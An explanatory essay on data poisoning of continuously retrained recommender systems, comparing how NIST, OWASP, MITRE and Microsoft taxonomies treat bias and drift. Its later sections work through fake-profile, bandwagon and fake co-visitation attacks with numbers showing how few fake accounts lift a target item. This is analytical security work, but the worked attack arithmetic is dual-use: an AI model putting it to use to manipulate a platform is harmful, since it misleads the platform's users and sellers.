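# Bias and drift as attack vectors against continuously retrained models

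## How retrained models learn from their users, and what bias and drift are

A continuously retrained model is a machine-learning model that its operator keeps updating, in batches or after every item, on data gathered while the model is in use. One example is a recommender system, which chooses the videos, products or posts each person sees. Spam filters, text auto-complete, fraud detection and some chatbots can work the same way. Much of the new data comes from what users click, rate, buy, report or type. Anyone who can open an account can therefore add to the data the next version learns from, and some people do so in bad faith.

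*The Tactics Techniques of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Sestito, 2022), written for the security company HiddenLayer, proposed the name "statistical attack" for attacks that exploit or induce bias or drift in a model. Both words have several meanings in the literature, but bias is roughly a systematic error or skew in a model's outputs, and drift is a change in the data over time. Both can arise without an attacker.

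### One turn of the cycle

Monolith, a recommendation system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shows the cycle at its fastest. When a user opens an app, a serving machine scores the available items with the current model and returns a ranked list. The system logs the features used in the scoring. The user sees part of the list, clicks one item, likes another and ignores the rest, and those actions go into a second log. A program called a joiner then uses a unique key for each request to match the actions with the features (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022, *Monolith*). Each pair becomes a training example, with the features as the input and the user's reaction as the label.

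Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps old features on disk until the purchase arrives. Ignored items far outnumber clicked ones, so the system trains on only a sample of the ignored items and corrects the predicted odds afterwards. Users and items that appear only a few times never get an embedding (the list of numbers that represents each one in the model), and embeddings left inactive long enough expire.

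A training machine reads the finished examples straight from the stream, updates the model and copies the changed embeddings to the serving machines about once a minute. It copies the rest of the network once a day. One user's click can therefore affect what other users see a few minutes later.

ByteDance has a commercial reason to update its models quickly. In a live experiment on an advertising model, Liu and colleagues found that this online training improved AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks clicked items above unclicked ones, by 14 to 18 per cent over ordinary batch training on each of seven days. The size of the gain depends heavily on the setting, though. In their simulation on a public set of advertising clicks, cutting the update interval from five hours to thirty minutes raised average AUC only from 79.66 to 79.80.

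*TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent recommender, built for live-stream advertising on the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, that serves more than 400 million daily users. It also trains continually on streaming logs and periodically sends new parameters to the serving machines. Training gives more weight to examples that end in an order or a shopping-cart click than to those that end in a brief visit to the live stream, so a fake visit would presumably move the model less than a fake order.

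*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the cycle to a feedback loop in which users produce data, a model is trained on the data, and the model serves users. The model's choices shape the log because users cannot click on an item that the system never displayed.

### What each way of updating forgets

Some operators retrain their models on user data more often than others, and some never do. Each approach has a different drawback. A model that is trained once and then frozen keeps everything it learned, but it becomes less accurate as users' tastes change because it doesn't learn from new data. Users can still trick it into making errors, but they can't alter the model itself.

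Companies commonly retrain their models periodically, usually daily or weekly according to *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2020). Here D₀, D₁, …, Dₜ are the data from successive periods, and Wₜ is the model's parameters after period t. Full retraining fits Wₜ to everything from D₀ to Dₜ. It loses no information, but it needs more resources as the archive grows, and a false rating from last year stays in the training set until somebody finds and deletes it. A variant that needs fewer resources trains on Dₜ plus a sample of the older data, but loses any information the sample misses.

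Fine-tuning, the simplest form of incremental updating, starts from the previous parameters Wₜ₋₁ and trains on Dₜ alone. With repeated updates, the effect of the old parameters fades and the model loses its knowledge of a user's lasting tastes. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, can be severe. Several systems are designed to limit it. LinkedIn's method in *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems* (2021) carries key quantities from the previous training forward as a statistical prior, a starting estimate that new data must outweigh. Ye and colleagues alternate between two kinds of update, so that training towards commercial reward does not overwrite what the model has learned from ordinary behaviour.

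Retraining on all past data is not always best, even for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine the old parameters with parameters learned from new data only, and tuned the combination to predict behaviour in the next period. On two real datasets, one of news reading and one of business reviews, their method gave more accurate recommendations than full retraining, so recent data evidently deserve extra weight in some settings.

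The fastest method updates the model after every item. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle in which the model makes a prediction, the true answer arrives some time later and reveals the error, and the algorithm updates the model with that example. Many such learners then discard the example, leaving no archive from which to rebuild the model. Others keep a sliding window of recent items and discard older ones. This is often called "online learning", but that term covers any learning from data that arrive in sequence, and the updates need not be incremental. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (2022) points out that some online methods refit the entire model after each new item.

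### Three things called bias

In the statistical sense, bias is the difference between what a model predicts on average and what is true. For a recommender, the error that matters is the average over all pairs of users and items:

L(f) = (1 / number of all pairs) × Σ error(f(u, i), r)

Here f(u, i) is the predicted reaction of user u to item i, and r is the real one. The operator cannot compute this sum because most users have never encountered most items, so training instead minimises the average error over the logged pairs. If the log were a random sample of all pairs, the two averages would differ only by chance. The log is not a random sample, and Chen and colleagues stress that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the difference.

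One cause is selection bias, which arises because people choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey that compared users' ratings of randomly picked items with their ratings of items they had picked themselves. When they chose for themselves, people mostly rated things they liked, and they were more likely to rate items they found especially good or bad. Clicks have a related problem, exposure bias, because a user who didn't click an item may have disliked it or may never have seen it. An item's position also distorts clicks, because people click what is at the top of a list whether or not it suits them.

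Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' preferences warrant. In most logs, a small share of items gets most of the interactions, and a model trained on such a log tends to score those items too high and treat obscure ones as unwanted. The feedback loop can then increase the skew.

In everyday speech, bias more often means unfair treatment of a group. Chen and colleagues give the example of job advertising, where earlier studies found that women saw fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs than men did. This differs from statistical error, because a model can predict accurately on average and still serve one group badly. The literature sometimes mixes the two senses. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines bias as uneven treatment of groups of users or items,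 which makes popularity bias a kind of unfairness towards the sellers of obscure goods.

### Two things called drift

Let x stand for an input, such as a news article, and y for the correct output, such as "relevant to this reader" or "not relevant". P(x) describes how often each kind of input arrives. P(y|x) is the probability that each output is correct for a given input. Data drift is a change in P(x), and concept drift is a change in P(y|x).

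Gama and colleagues illustrate the difference between data drift and concept drift with a reader who follows property news while looking for an apartment. Data drift occurs when the news site appoints a new editor and the style of the articles changes, but articles about homes remain relevant to the reader and those about holiday houses remain irrelevant. Concept drift occurs when the reader buys a home and starts planning holidays. The same articles keep arriving, but now the ones about holiday houses are relevant and the ones about homes are not, so a model that learned the reader's earlier interests is wrong.

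An operator can detect a change in P(x) from the inputs alone, but detecting a change in P(y|x) typically requires labels, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. In a recommender, those labels are users' clicks and ratings, so the evidence that tastes have changed comes from accounts that an attacker might control.

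The terminology for drift is also unsettled. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) report in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that many researchers call a change in P(x) "virtual drift" and a change in P(y|x) "real drift". Cerqueira and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Sestito's article defines both kinds of drift as a model's *susceptibility* to change, which makes them properties of the model and not of the data.

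Drift also takes different forms in time. Sudden drift switches from an old distribution D₀ to a new one D₁ at a single moment. Sestito's example of concept drift comes close: after the outbreak of Covid-19, people who typed "coronavirus" into a search engine wanted pages about one disease, and results that had served well before became less useful. In gradual drift the old and new patterns alternate for a while, like a reader who keeps going back to apartment listings between holiday searches. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, model this with a number that grows from 0 to 1 as the drift proceeds from item t₁ to item t₂:

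αⱼ = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The larger αⱼ is, the more likely item j is to come from D₁. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. Korycki and Krawczyk write it as the mixture (1 − αⱼ)D₀ + αⱼD₁. Taken literally, this mixture can give each individual item the same distribution as gradual drift does, so the sensor example conveys the idea better than the formula.

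Not every change in the data counts as drift. A single abnormal value is an outlier, and a model should not adapt to it. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) also excludes predictable changes, such as hotter weather every summer, because a model should already have learned that pattern.

### The attacker

The typical attacker needs only an ordinary account, not access to the company's computers. With an account, the attacker can visit pages, click, like, post, rate and write reviews, and on many services can also report content. Each action may become a training example, and one person can run many accounts.

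Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, features and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, such as the list of recommendations that an account receives. Everything in between is grey-box. Roy and colleagues consider only black-box attacks realistic against working recommenders. It is plausible to rule out white-box attacks, but ruling out grey-box attacks seems too strong, since their definition of grey-box includes knowing the general type of algorithm, and ByteDance and Kuaishou have published theirs. Sestito expects attackers to start with black-box access and learn more about the system through queries, public sources or careless marketing posts.

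Attacks also differ in when they happen. Evasion attacks target a finished model as it makes a decision. Spammers, for example, have long added innocent words to their messages so that a filter lets them through. This doesn't change the filter. Other attacks target training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses this timing as one of its main criteria for classifying attacks. Continuous retraining blurs the distinction. If a filter later learns from the messages it let through, a successful evasion may become a wrongly labelled training example. Sestito coined "statistical attack" partly because exploiting bias and drift fits neither category neatly.

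Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. The attacker may want the model to perform worse in general, or to err only on chosen inputs and handle everything else correctly. The narrower attack can go unnoticed for a long time. Changing existing records usually requires inside access, but if the model retrains on user activity, anyone with an account can add new ones.

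Attackers usually manipulate recommenders through fake profiles, which are accounts with invented ratings, clicks or reviews. The attackers generally want the system to recommend a particular item, called the target item, more or less often. Earlier researchers called this practice "shilling" or "profile injection", and Roy and colleagues classify it as data poisoning.

Operators retrain a model so that it responds to changes in user behavior, and fake profiles exploit that responsiveness. Suppose that a song nobody played last week gets ten thousand plays overnight. A popular film may have used it, or somebody may have rented the accounts that played it. If the operator makes the model ignore sudden surges, it will miss the genuine ones too. Gama and colleagues require an adaptive model to follow drift and resist noise, but by noise they mean random variation, whereas an attacker's examples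 can agree with one another and persist for days, as a real change in taste does. Korycki and Krawczyk found that existing drift detectors, the programs that signal when a model should adapt, could not tell real drift from adversarial drift, and they developed their own detector to address the problem.

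## Where threat taxonomies place bias and drift

A threat taxonomy classifies ways to attack a system, and sometimes ways it can fail without an attacker. Organisations use these taxonomies to decide which dangers to plan for and which team should handle an incident. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports that Microsoft changed its company-wide process for developing secure software in light of the paper's taxonomy. If a taxonomy omits bias and drift, a security team that relies on it may leave both to the data scientists.

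### HiddenLayer's proposal

Sestito's article mostly surveys established attacks. Late in the article, Sestito writes that bias and drift "might also be considered attack vectors, albeit in the nontraditional ...". An attack vector is normally a route by which an attacker reaches a target, such as an infected email attachment. Bias and drift are statistical properties, and Sestito still treats them as such, but points out that an attacker can exploit them. The attacker might do so to damage a company's reputation or to make its model misclassify something.

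Sestito places these attacks somewhere between training time and decision time. When a company trains a model once and leaves it alone, people tend to think about bias and drift only during training or retraining. But when a recommender trains continually on incoming data, an attacker can study its outputs and influence both bias and drift while it is in use.

The article uses "statistical attack" in two senses. At first, the term means an attack that relies on anomalies the model already has. Later, it also covers attacks that poison the training data to introduce bias or induce data drift. Only the wider definition includes a seller who uses fake profiles to simulate demand, and it also includes most other data poisoning.

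Sestito's definition of drift as susceptibility to change is also a problem, because a model would then have drift even in a week when the data did not change. An attacker could not "induce" drift by adding false data, since the susceptibility would already be there. Yet the article describes attackers inducing drift, which makes sense only if drift means a change in the data, as it usually does. A security team would respond differently to a weakness such as susceptibility than to an event such as a change in the data.

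The article uses "bias" to mean both statistical error and prejudice, without separating the two. It equates high bias with underfitting, where a model is too simple to capture the pattern in its data, and low bias with overfitting, where a model learns the noise as well. (The usual mark of overfitting is high variance, where predictions depend heavily on which examples were in the training set.) The article then describes a mortgage model "with high bias" that refuses minority applicants more often. But an underfitted model need not treat any group unfairly, and a model that fits its data very well can reproduce decades of discrimination by lenders. Two engineers told to look for attacks on "bias" could therefore look for different things.

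### How other taxonomies classify the same events

Suppose a seller opens two hundred accounts on a shopping site and uses them to buy and praise one product. The recommender retrains overnight and starts showing the product to people who have no use for it. Several published taxonomies could classify this incident.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, in its March 2025 edition, is the most detailed. OWASP, a largely volunteer community that publishes free security guidance, has two relevant resources. The first is a list of the ten main security risks in machine learning, still marked as a draft at version 0.3, which includes "model skewing" under the code ML08:2023 (OWASP, 2023). The second is the AI Exchange, a longer guide that includes *Development-time threats*. *ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit MITRE revises several times a year, is a catalogue of techniques for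 attacking AI systems. The taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues is the oldest of the group and the only one built around the difference between intentional and unintentional failures.

| Taxonomy and version | The seller's fake accounts | Bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sestito, August 2022 | Data poisoning, and also a statistical attack in the wide sense | Attack vector | Attack vector |
| Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025 | Poisoning: training stage, integrity violation, control of training data, little knowledge of the model | No attack type of its own | A reason to retrain, which can give attackers an opening |
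| OWASP, ML08:2023 Model Skewing, draft 0.3 | Manipulation of the training data's distribution through the feedback loop | A cause of weakness | No entry of its own; a sudden change in distribution is a possible sign of poisoning |
| OWASP, AI Exchange, August 2026 | Data poisoning, under development-time threats | A possible result of malicious training | Anomalies in the data's distribution are a possible sign of an attack |
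| MITRE, *ATLAS*, July 2026 | Training data poisoning, by manipulating feedback | A possible effect of poisoning | Nearest entry: "Erode AI Model Integrity", a loss of performance that an attacker causes |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, November 2019 | Poisoning, an intentional failure | No entry | "Distributional shifts", an unintentional failure |

The fake accounts fit under some form of poisoning in every taxonomy, although OWASP's list of ten gives them a separate name. The taxonomies differ much more on bias and drift.

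Timing is one reason these attacks are hard to classify. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during the training stage, but in practice they also count each update after a model's release as training. They observe that attackers targeting Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal produced harmful examples after release and relied on later updates to train the models on them. They take these incidents as evidence of the risks of online learning but do not create a new class of attack for them.

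OWASP's AI Exchange handles timing less neatly. It lists data poisoning among development-time threats, but one of its examples happens while the system is in operation, when fake accounts post positive reviews so that a recommender will promote a product. OWASP does warn that continuous training puts some of the training data in the live environment, where it needs protection. It recommends measures such as encryption and limits on who can open the stored data. These stop an intruder from altering reviews in the database, but a customer can still write a false one. The controls that might help are elsewhere in the guide, under data quality.

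According to O'Reilly's *Known Security Risks of ML Systems*, contamination happens when the system takes in data, and its effects appear when the system trains. For the shopping site, this means the attack happens in the afternoon and affects the model a few hours later.

Another way to sort attacks is by the attacker's capabilities. Vassilev and colleagues list six, including control of training data, control of the model and the ability to query it. They also separate attackers who can choose the labels on their training examples from those who cannot. In a recommender, the label is the user's own reaction, so the seller controls it. Someone who uploads a file to a malware-scanning service controls the file, but antivirus software may supply the label. Both people might change the training data, but calling each case a "statistical attack" would obscure how much harder the uploader's job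 is.

"Control of training data" is a coarse description because it covers both a customer with an account and someone who has broken into the database. MITRE's entry on training data poisoning has a similar gap, since the seller used neither of the two routes it names, access to the training pipeline and compromise of a supplier. The seller fits the entry only because its current wording also mentions manipulation of feedback and data collection.

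Siva Kumar and colleagues address this point more directly by asking, for each intentional failure, whether the attacker breaks the traditional rules on access. For poisoning, they answer no. They also class poisoning as a violation of integrity, which they define as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. This definition is awkward to apply to continuous retraining. On the shopping site, the seller has permission to write reviews, and the reviews modify the model.

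### Intent, and the failures that nobody intended

Siva Kumar and colleagues list seventeen kinds of failure, eleven intentional and six unintentional. They class poisoning as intentional and distributional shift as unintentional. In one poisoning example they cite, from research on a model that predicts doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, malicious samples at a rate of 8 per cent changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. Their example of distributional shift is a simulated agent that learned to reach a goal without touching lava, then failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.

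The two examples are easy to tell apart because the researchers knew what they had done. An operator who sees a model's accuracy fall usually doesn't know whether the cause is an attack, a change in fashion or a broken sensor. The taxonomy groups failures by cause, so the operator has to find the cause before classifying the failure.

Other security documents exclude accidents more firmly. Microsoft's "bug bar", a guide for ranking reported security problems, follows the taxonomy of Siva Kumar and colleagues but keeps only the intentional failures. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws such as ordinary inaccuracy. OWASP's AI Exchange treats false facts that enter a training set by accident as a real risk but not a security matter. OWASP's list of ten, however, covers some problems that involve no attacker, such as poor security habits in engineering.

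Pillar Security's *Undetected Model Drift/Degradation*, an entry in the vendor's framework of AI risks, describes a model whose accuracy declines for months while nobody retrains it, and mentions no attacker. It recommends monitoring performance, detecting drift and setting triggers for retraining, which are sensible measures if customers' habits have really changed. But if an attacker caused the drift, an automatic trigger may make the model learn from the attacker's data sooner.

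Bias is even harder to find in these lists. None of the seventeen failures is bias, in either the statistical or the unfair sense. A post on the threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends comments on how little Microsoft's guidance includes on bias. It discusses whether "distributional shifts" might cover it, but argues that they don't, because a model can acquire bias from perfectly representative training data. This objection seems right. If lenders in some city have always turned down a certain group, a model trained on an accurate sample of their decisions will learn to do the same, without any shift in the distribution.

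### Weakness, means or damage

OWASP's sample risk assessments have separate columns for the attack vector, the security weakness and the impact. These columns are useful for testing Sestito's proposal, because sources differ on where bias belongs. Sestito calls bias a vector, OWASP lists data bias as a possible cause of the weakness behind model skewing, and MITRE mentions biased behaviour among the possible effects of poisoned data. Each of these readings fits some cases.

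Bias can be an existing weakness that an attacker exploits. Suppose a mortgage model already refuses minority applicants more often than other applicants with the same finances. An attacker who wants to hurt the lender sends the model matched applications, records the difference in refusal rates and publishes it. The bias is unfair treatment of a group, the attacker's means is query access to the model, and the damage is to the lender's reputation. The attack changes neither the model nor its training data.

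Sestito explicitly includes attackers who look for existing bias to cause this kind of harm, and no entry on poisoning would cover that. But it is doubtful whether this is an attack. A journalist or regulator might run the same test and publish the same result, and the applicants would be better off. Vassilev and colleagues recognise three objectives for attacks on predictive models: disrupting availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. Exposing the lender does not clearly achieve any of them.

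In OWASP's example of model skewing, drift is the means of attack. A bank retrains its credit model on feedback about earlier loans. An attacker who wants a loan submits false feedback indicating that the bank approved high-risk applicants in the past, which makes the next version of the model more likely to approve the attacker. In the previous section's terms, the attacker has changed P(y|x), the relation between an applicant's details and the recorded outcome. This is adversarial drift, but only in the bank's records, since applicants are as likely to repay as before. Even here, "false feedback" describes the attacker's action more precisely than "drift", which describes its effect on the statistics.

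In the shopping site example, bias is the damage the attack causes. Before the attack, the recommender's predictions for the product may have been about right on average. After the overnight retraining, they are too high for nearly everyone. This is bias in the sense of statistical error, and the seller caused it with fake accounts.

These roles can change as the model keeps retraining. The morning after the attack, real customers see the product near the top of their lists, and some click on it. Those clicks, which happen only because of the earlier fraud, enter the next round of training. The error caused by the attack is now a weakness that the seller can exploit without more fake purchases. A fixed label for the incident doesn't capture this sequence, and neither does a single entry on poisoning unless it includes the fact that the model learns from clicks on its own recommendations.

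The same example is hard to classify under OWASP's AI Exchange for another reason. OWASP divides data poisoning into targeted attacks, which produce wrong answers to unusual inputs, and sabotage, which affects regular inputs and is therefore relatively easy to detect. The seller's attack targets one product, but it affects regular inputs, since ordinary shoppers see the result. It may still go unnoticed for a while, because one unsuitable product among thousands of recommendations may hardly change the recommender's average accuracy.

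### The case for a separate category

The best argument for making statistical attacks a category is that a shared name might lead data scientists and security teams to compare their evidence. In many companies, data scientists watch for drift and a security team watches for intruders. When a drift detector raises an alarm, the data scientists retrain the model, and the security team never hears about it because Microsoft's bug bar and similar guides don't treat drift as a security problem. This is more pressing because Korycki and Krawczyk found that existing detectors could not tell real drift from adversarial drift, so the alarm alone does not show which team should respond. Sestito offers no evidence that a new name would change what companies do, but there is a clear gap between what the two teams watch for.

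Continuously trained models are another argument for Sestito's category, which allows for both decision time and training time. A click on ByteDance's recommender, for example, belongs to both.

But an existing taxonomy can do this too. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker teaches a model to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and later presents the trigger to get the desired answer. Vassilev and colleagues classify this attack even though, as they note, it requires control of both the training data and the inputs the model receives after release. They could describe an attack on a recommender in the same way, as one action with effects at two stages.

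Vassilev and colleagues also give an example that supports Sestito's emphasis on drift. Operators of industrial plants use models to detect attacks on their control systems, and they often retrain these models on data from the running plant because the machinery's normal readings change over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor while the data are being collected, so that the new model accepts such signals as normal and misses a real attack later. The attacker has this opportunity because ordinary drift leads the operators to retrain, and someone who thinks only about poisoned data could overlook drift's role.

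The paper lists this under availability poisoning, which degrades a model as a whole. That is odd, because the attacker wants the detector to miss particular events and has no reason to degrade it otherwise. The paper's definition of an integrity violation, in which the model produces the predictions an attacker wants, seems to fit better. Established categories can also be vague, so the vagueness of Sestito's proposal is not by itself a reason to reject it.

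### The case against

A more serious objection is that the category duplicates data poisoning. Sestito's own article discusses the manipulation of recommenders under data poisoning, and later describes poisoning as the way an attacker might introduce bias or induce drift.

OWASP's list of ten keeps both categories. Data poisoning (ML02:2023) is manipulation of the training data, and model skewing (ML08:2023) is manipulation of the *distribution* of the training data. Adding false examples nearly always alters the distribution, so most cases of one are also cases of the other. Yet OWASP's sample assessments rate model skewing as easy to exploit (5) and data poisoning as moderate (3). OWASP cautions that these ratings apply only to its sample scenarios, but a company that used the list to set priorities could still give the same fake accounts two different ratings.

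The advice for the two entries also overlaps, and some of it does not suit a continuously retrained model. For data poisoning, OWASP recommends keeping training data separate from production data, which a recommender that learns from its users can't fully do. For model skewing, it recommends giving only authorised staff access to the feedback loop. On a shopping site, the customers *are* the feedback loop. (A narrower meaning of model skewing is more useful: poisoning that moves a classifier's learned boundary between good and bad in the attacker's favour.)

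The other main objection is that listing bias and drift alongside attacks such as poisoning and evasion mixes causes with effects. Poisoning and evasion are things an attacker does, whereas bias is a state of the model that may have existed for years or may result from a recent attack. OWASP's entry on model skewing has this problem within a single table cell, which lists manipulation by an attacker as one cause of the weakness that the attacker is supposed to exploit.

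Taken literally, the category would also include almost every attack except privacy attacks and ordinary break-ins. An evasion attack succeeds because the model already makes errors on certain inputs. Those errors are anomalies, so evasion is a statistical attack by Sestito's narrow definition. A backdoor makes a model err systematically whenever the trigger is present. That is bias in the statistical sense, so a backdoor is a statistical attack by the wide definition.

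Neither OWASP's 2023 list nor NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes the term as an entry. On balance that seems right, because bias and drift are more useful for describing an attack than as a class of attack. A record of the shopping-site incident could classify it as data poisoning through ordinary accounts, note that the recommender retrains every night on customer behaviour, and give the result as a systematic error in favour of one product. If the seller had also exploited the recommender's existing tendency to recommend popular goods, the record could list that popularity bias as the weakness.

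MITRE already separates some of these details. Its poisoning entries describe an action, while "Erode AI Model Integrity" describes a harm, in which a model's performance declines and its owner wastes money on repairs and on doing the work by hand. "Erode Dataset Integrity" covers damage to the data, which can take people time to correct. Even if engineers restored last week's model, the seller's false reviews would remain in the shop's archive, and the model would learn from them again at the next full retraining.

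## How attackers exploit a bias the recommender already has

An attacker can exploit a recommender's existing bias toward popular items by pushing a target item until the model begins to favour it, or by linking the target to items the model already favours. In both cases, as in the shopping-site example, real users' clicks then help promote the target.

### How popular items stay popular

Popularity bias can feed itself, because clicks on recommended hits give the next version of the model still more examples of them. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, describe this with a formula. Let P be the average popularity of the items in the log, and let |D| be the number of ratings the log holds. Suppose that the recommended items are more popular than the average by an amount θ, and that users add K of them to the log.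 The new average is then about

P + K × θ / (|D| + K)

If the log holds 1,000,000 ratings, users add 10,000, and the recommended films have on average 200 more ratings than the films in the log, the log's average rises by about 2. This increase is small, but it repeats because the next model learns from the more skewed log. The formula assumes that θ is positive but doesn't prove that it remains positive. The growth would stop if the recommended films were no more popular on average than the films in the log.

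Mansoury and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of recommendation and retraining on MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Under all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average as the rounds went on. Women's profiles moved further from their original tastes than those of men, who had supplied three quarters of the ratings. The simulated users chose films by their position in the list and never turned one down because they disliked it, which probably makes the feedback loop look stronger than it would be in practice.

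In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied how often simulated users followed a recommender's suggestions. The simulation started from real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and ran for two years, with retraining every month. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items take nearly all the sales. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the coefficient ended at 0.71 if users never followed the recommendations and 0.95 if they always did. When users followed 80 per cent of the recommendations instead of 20 per cent, coffee, the most popular item, had 36 per cent more purchases and electrical outlets had 86 per cent fewer.

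The effect was much milder on listening data from the music site Last.fm, where the top tracks gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them. On both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time, so the loop's effect seems to level off before one item gets all the interactions.

How strongly a recommender favours popular items depends on its algorithm. In an earlier version of the simulation, described in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm called LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items when users always followed its recommendations. The overlap between different users' purchases rose by up to 110 per cent. With another algorithm, NeuMF, purchases were about as spread out as they were without a recommender, and the overlap fell by up to a third. NeuMF was also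 the most accurate of the seven methods tested, so an accurate recommender need not have a strong popularity bias.

Newer designs may be less prone to the problem. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied recommenders that represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate the codes one by one, as a language model generates words. They simulated up to 20,000 shoppers with language models and retrained the recommenders 15 times. The generative recommenders generally kept showing shoppers a wider range of products than two older designs did, but the codes they generated could still become more concentrated. Because several items can share a code, a shift towards one code may favour a whole group of products. An attacker might benefit if the target item shared codes with bestsellers, although the simulation included no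 attackers.

People can produce a similar effect without a learned model. In the MusicLab experiment by Salganik and colleagues, visitors to a website could listen to and download unknown songs. Some visitors belonged to one of eight separate "worlds", each of which ranked the songs by downloads and showed the counts. The worlds developed quite differently even though they offered the same songs, as Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015) recount in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*. Chen and colleagues call people's tendency to behave like the majority "conformity bias" and point out that it can reinforce itself.

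### What a single false push can do

Suppose that two equally good items each get half of the exposure, and that fake clicks lift the first to 55 per cent. In each later round, the system gives the items exposure in proportion to their previous shares raised to a power a, and real users click in proportion to what they see. If the first item's share is s, its next share is

s′ = sᵃ / (sᵃ + (1 − s)ᵃ)

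| Power a | After the push | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50.6% |

With a = 2, the attacker adds five percentage points and real users add another 28. With a = 1, the attacker's advantage stays the same. With a = 0.5, it is nearly gone after three rounds.

Real recommenders have no parameter *a*, but a fixed-length list can act like a high value of it. A list with 20 places shows the item ranked 20th but not the one ranked 21st, however close their scores are. A small increase in score at that boundary can take an item from no exposure to a great deal.

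Maldonado and colleagues analyse a more general version of this rule, in which products also differ in quality. A product's quality is the chance that someone who tries it then buys it. They prove that if the power is below 1 and the products stay in fixed positions on the page, market shares settle at values that don't depend on how the market started. At exactly 1, the best product eventually takes the whole market if the page lists products in order of quality. Above 1, one product usually takes the whole market, and early events can decide which one.

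In the two-item example, whether the push succeeds depends on both the quality of the items and the power a. Suppose the second item is 10 per cent better, so that people who see it are 10 per cent more likely to click. With a = 1, the first item's share falls from 55 to 52.6, 50.3 and then 47.9 per cent, so the push fails. With a = 2, the first item wins if the push takes its share above about 52.4 per cent, so a push to 55 per cent succeeds.

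The toy model leaves out several things that would slow an attacker down. It uses only the clicks from the last round, like a system fine-tuned only on new data. If the system instead kept every click, and each round added as many as the original log held, then with a = 2 the first item's share of the log would reach only about 62 per cent after three rounds, compared with 83 per cent in the table. The model also leaves out differences in personal taste, so everyone sees the same two items in the same proportions. Users never tire of the leading item, and the operator never finds and deletes the fake clicks. However, the attacker in the model adds fake clicks only once, and a real one could continue.

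### Attaching the target to favoured items

An attacker can make an item look as if it belongs with already popular items, instead of making the item itself popular. The oldest such method is the bandwagon attack, which *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang et al., 2025) traces to Mobasher et al. (2005). Each fake profile gives high ratings to the target item and a few well-known hits. Many real users like the same hits, so the fake profiles resemble theirs, and a recommender that looks for people with similar tastes recommends the target to them. The attacker doesn't need to see the platform's data, because bestseller lists and charts are public. In the reverse version, fake profiles give low ratings to the target and to items that most people dislike.

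Popularity is only a rough guide to influence, since a film with many ratings may have little influence if its audience has nothing else in common. Researchers call an item a "power item" if it strongly affects which other items the system recommends, and a user a "power user" if their ratings strongly affect other people's recommendations. An attacker can link the target item to power items, or create fake profiles that imitate power users. Finding the power items usually takes more knowledge than looking up which items are popular. In 2014, Seminario and Wilson studied power item attacks on item-based recommenders, which compare items rather than users.

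Item-based recommenders are behind features such as "People who viewed this also viewed". The system counts how many people visited both of two items and adjusts for how popular each one is. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when an attacker fakes these joint visits. One common measure, which Amazon has described using, is cosine similarity:

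similarity = visitors to both items / √(visitors to the first × visitors to the second)

Suppose a popular item has 1,000 visitors and the target has 10, with none in common, so their similarity is 0. The attacker creates 50 fake profiles that visit both. The popular item now has 1,050 visitors and the target has 60, so their similarity is 50 / √(1,050 × 60), or about 0.20. A rival item with 100 visitors, 40 of whom also visited the popular item, has a similarity to it of 40 / √(1,050 × 100), or about 0.12. The target now ranks above the rival on the popular item's page, even though no real person has visited both the target and the popular item.

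The adjustment for popularity helps the attacker. If the target had started with 1,000 visitors, the same 50 fake profiles would have produced a similarity of only about 0.05, well below the rival's. YouTube's published method divided by the product of the two visitor counts, without the square root, which favours obscure items even more. To compensate, YouTube excluded items with very few views.

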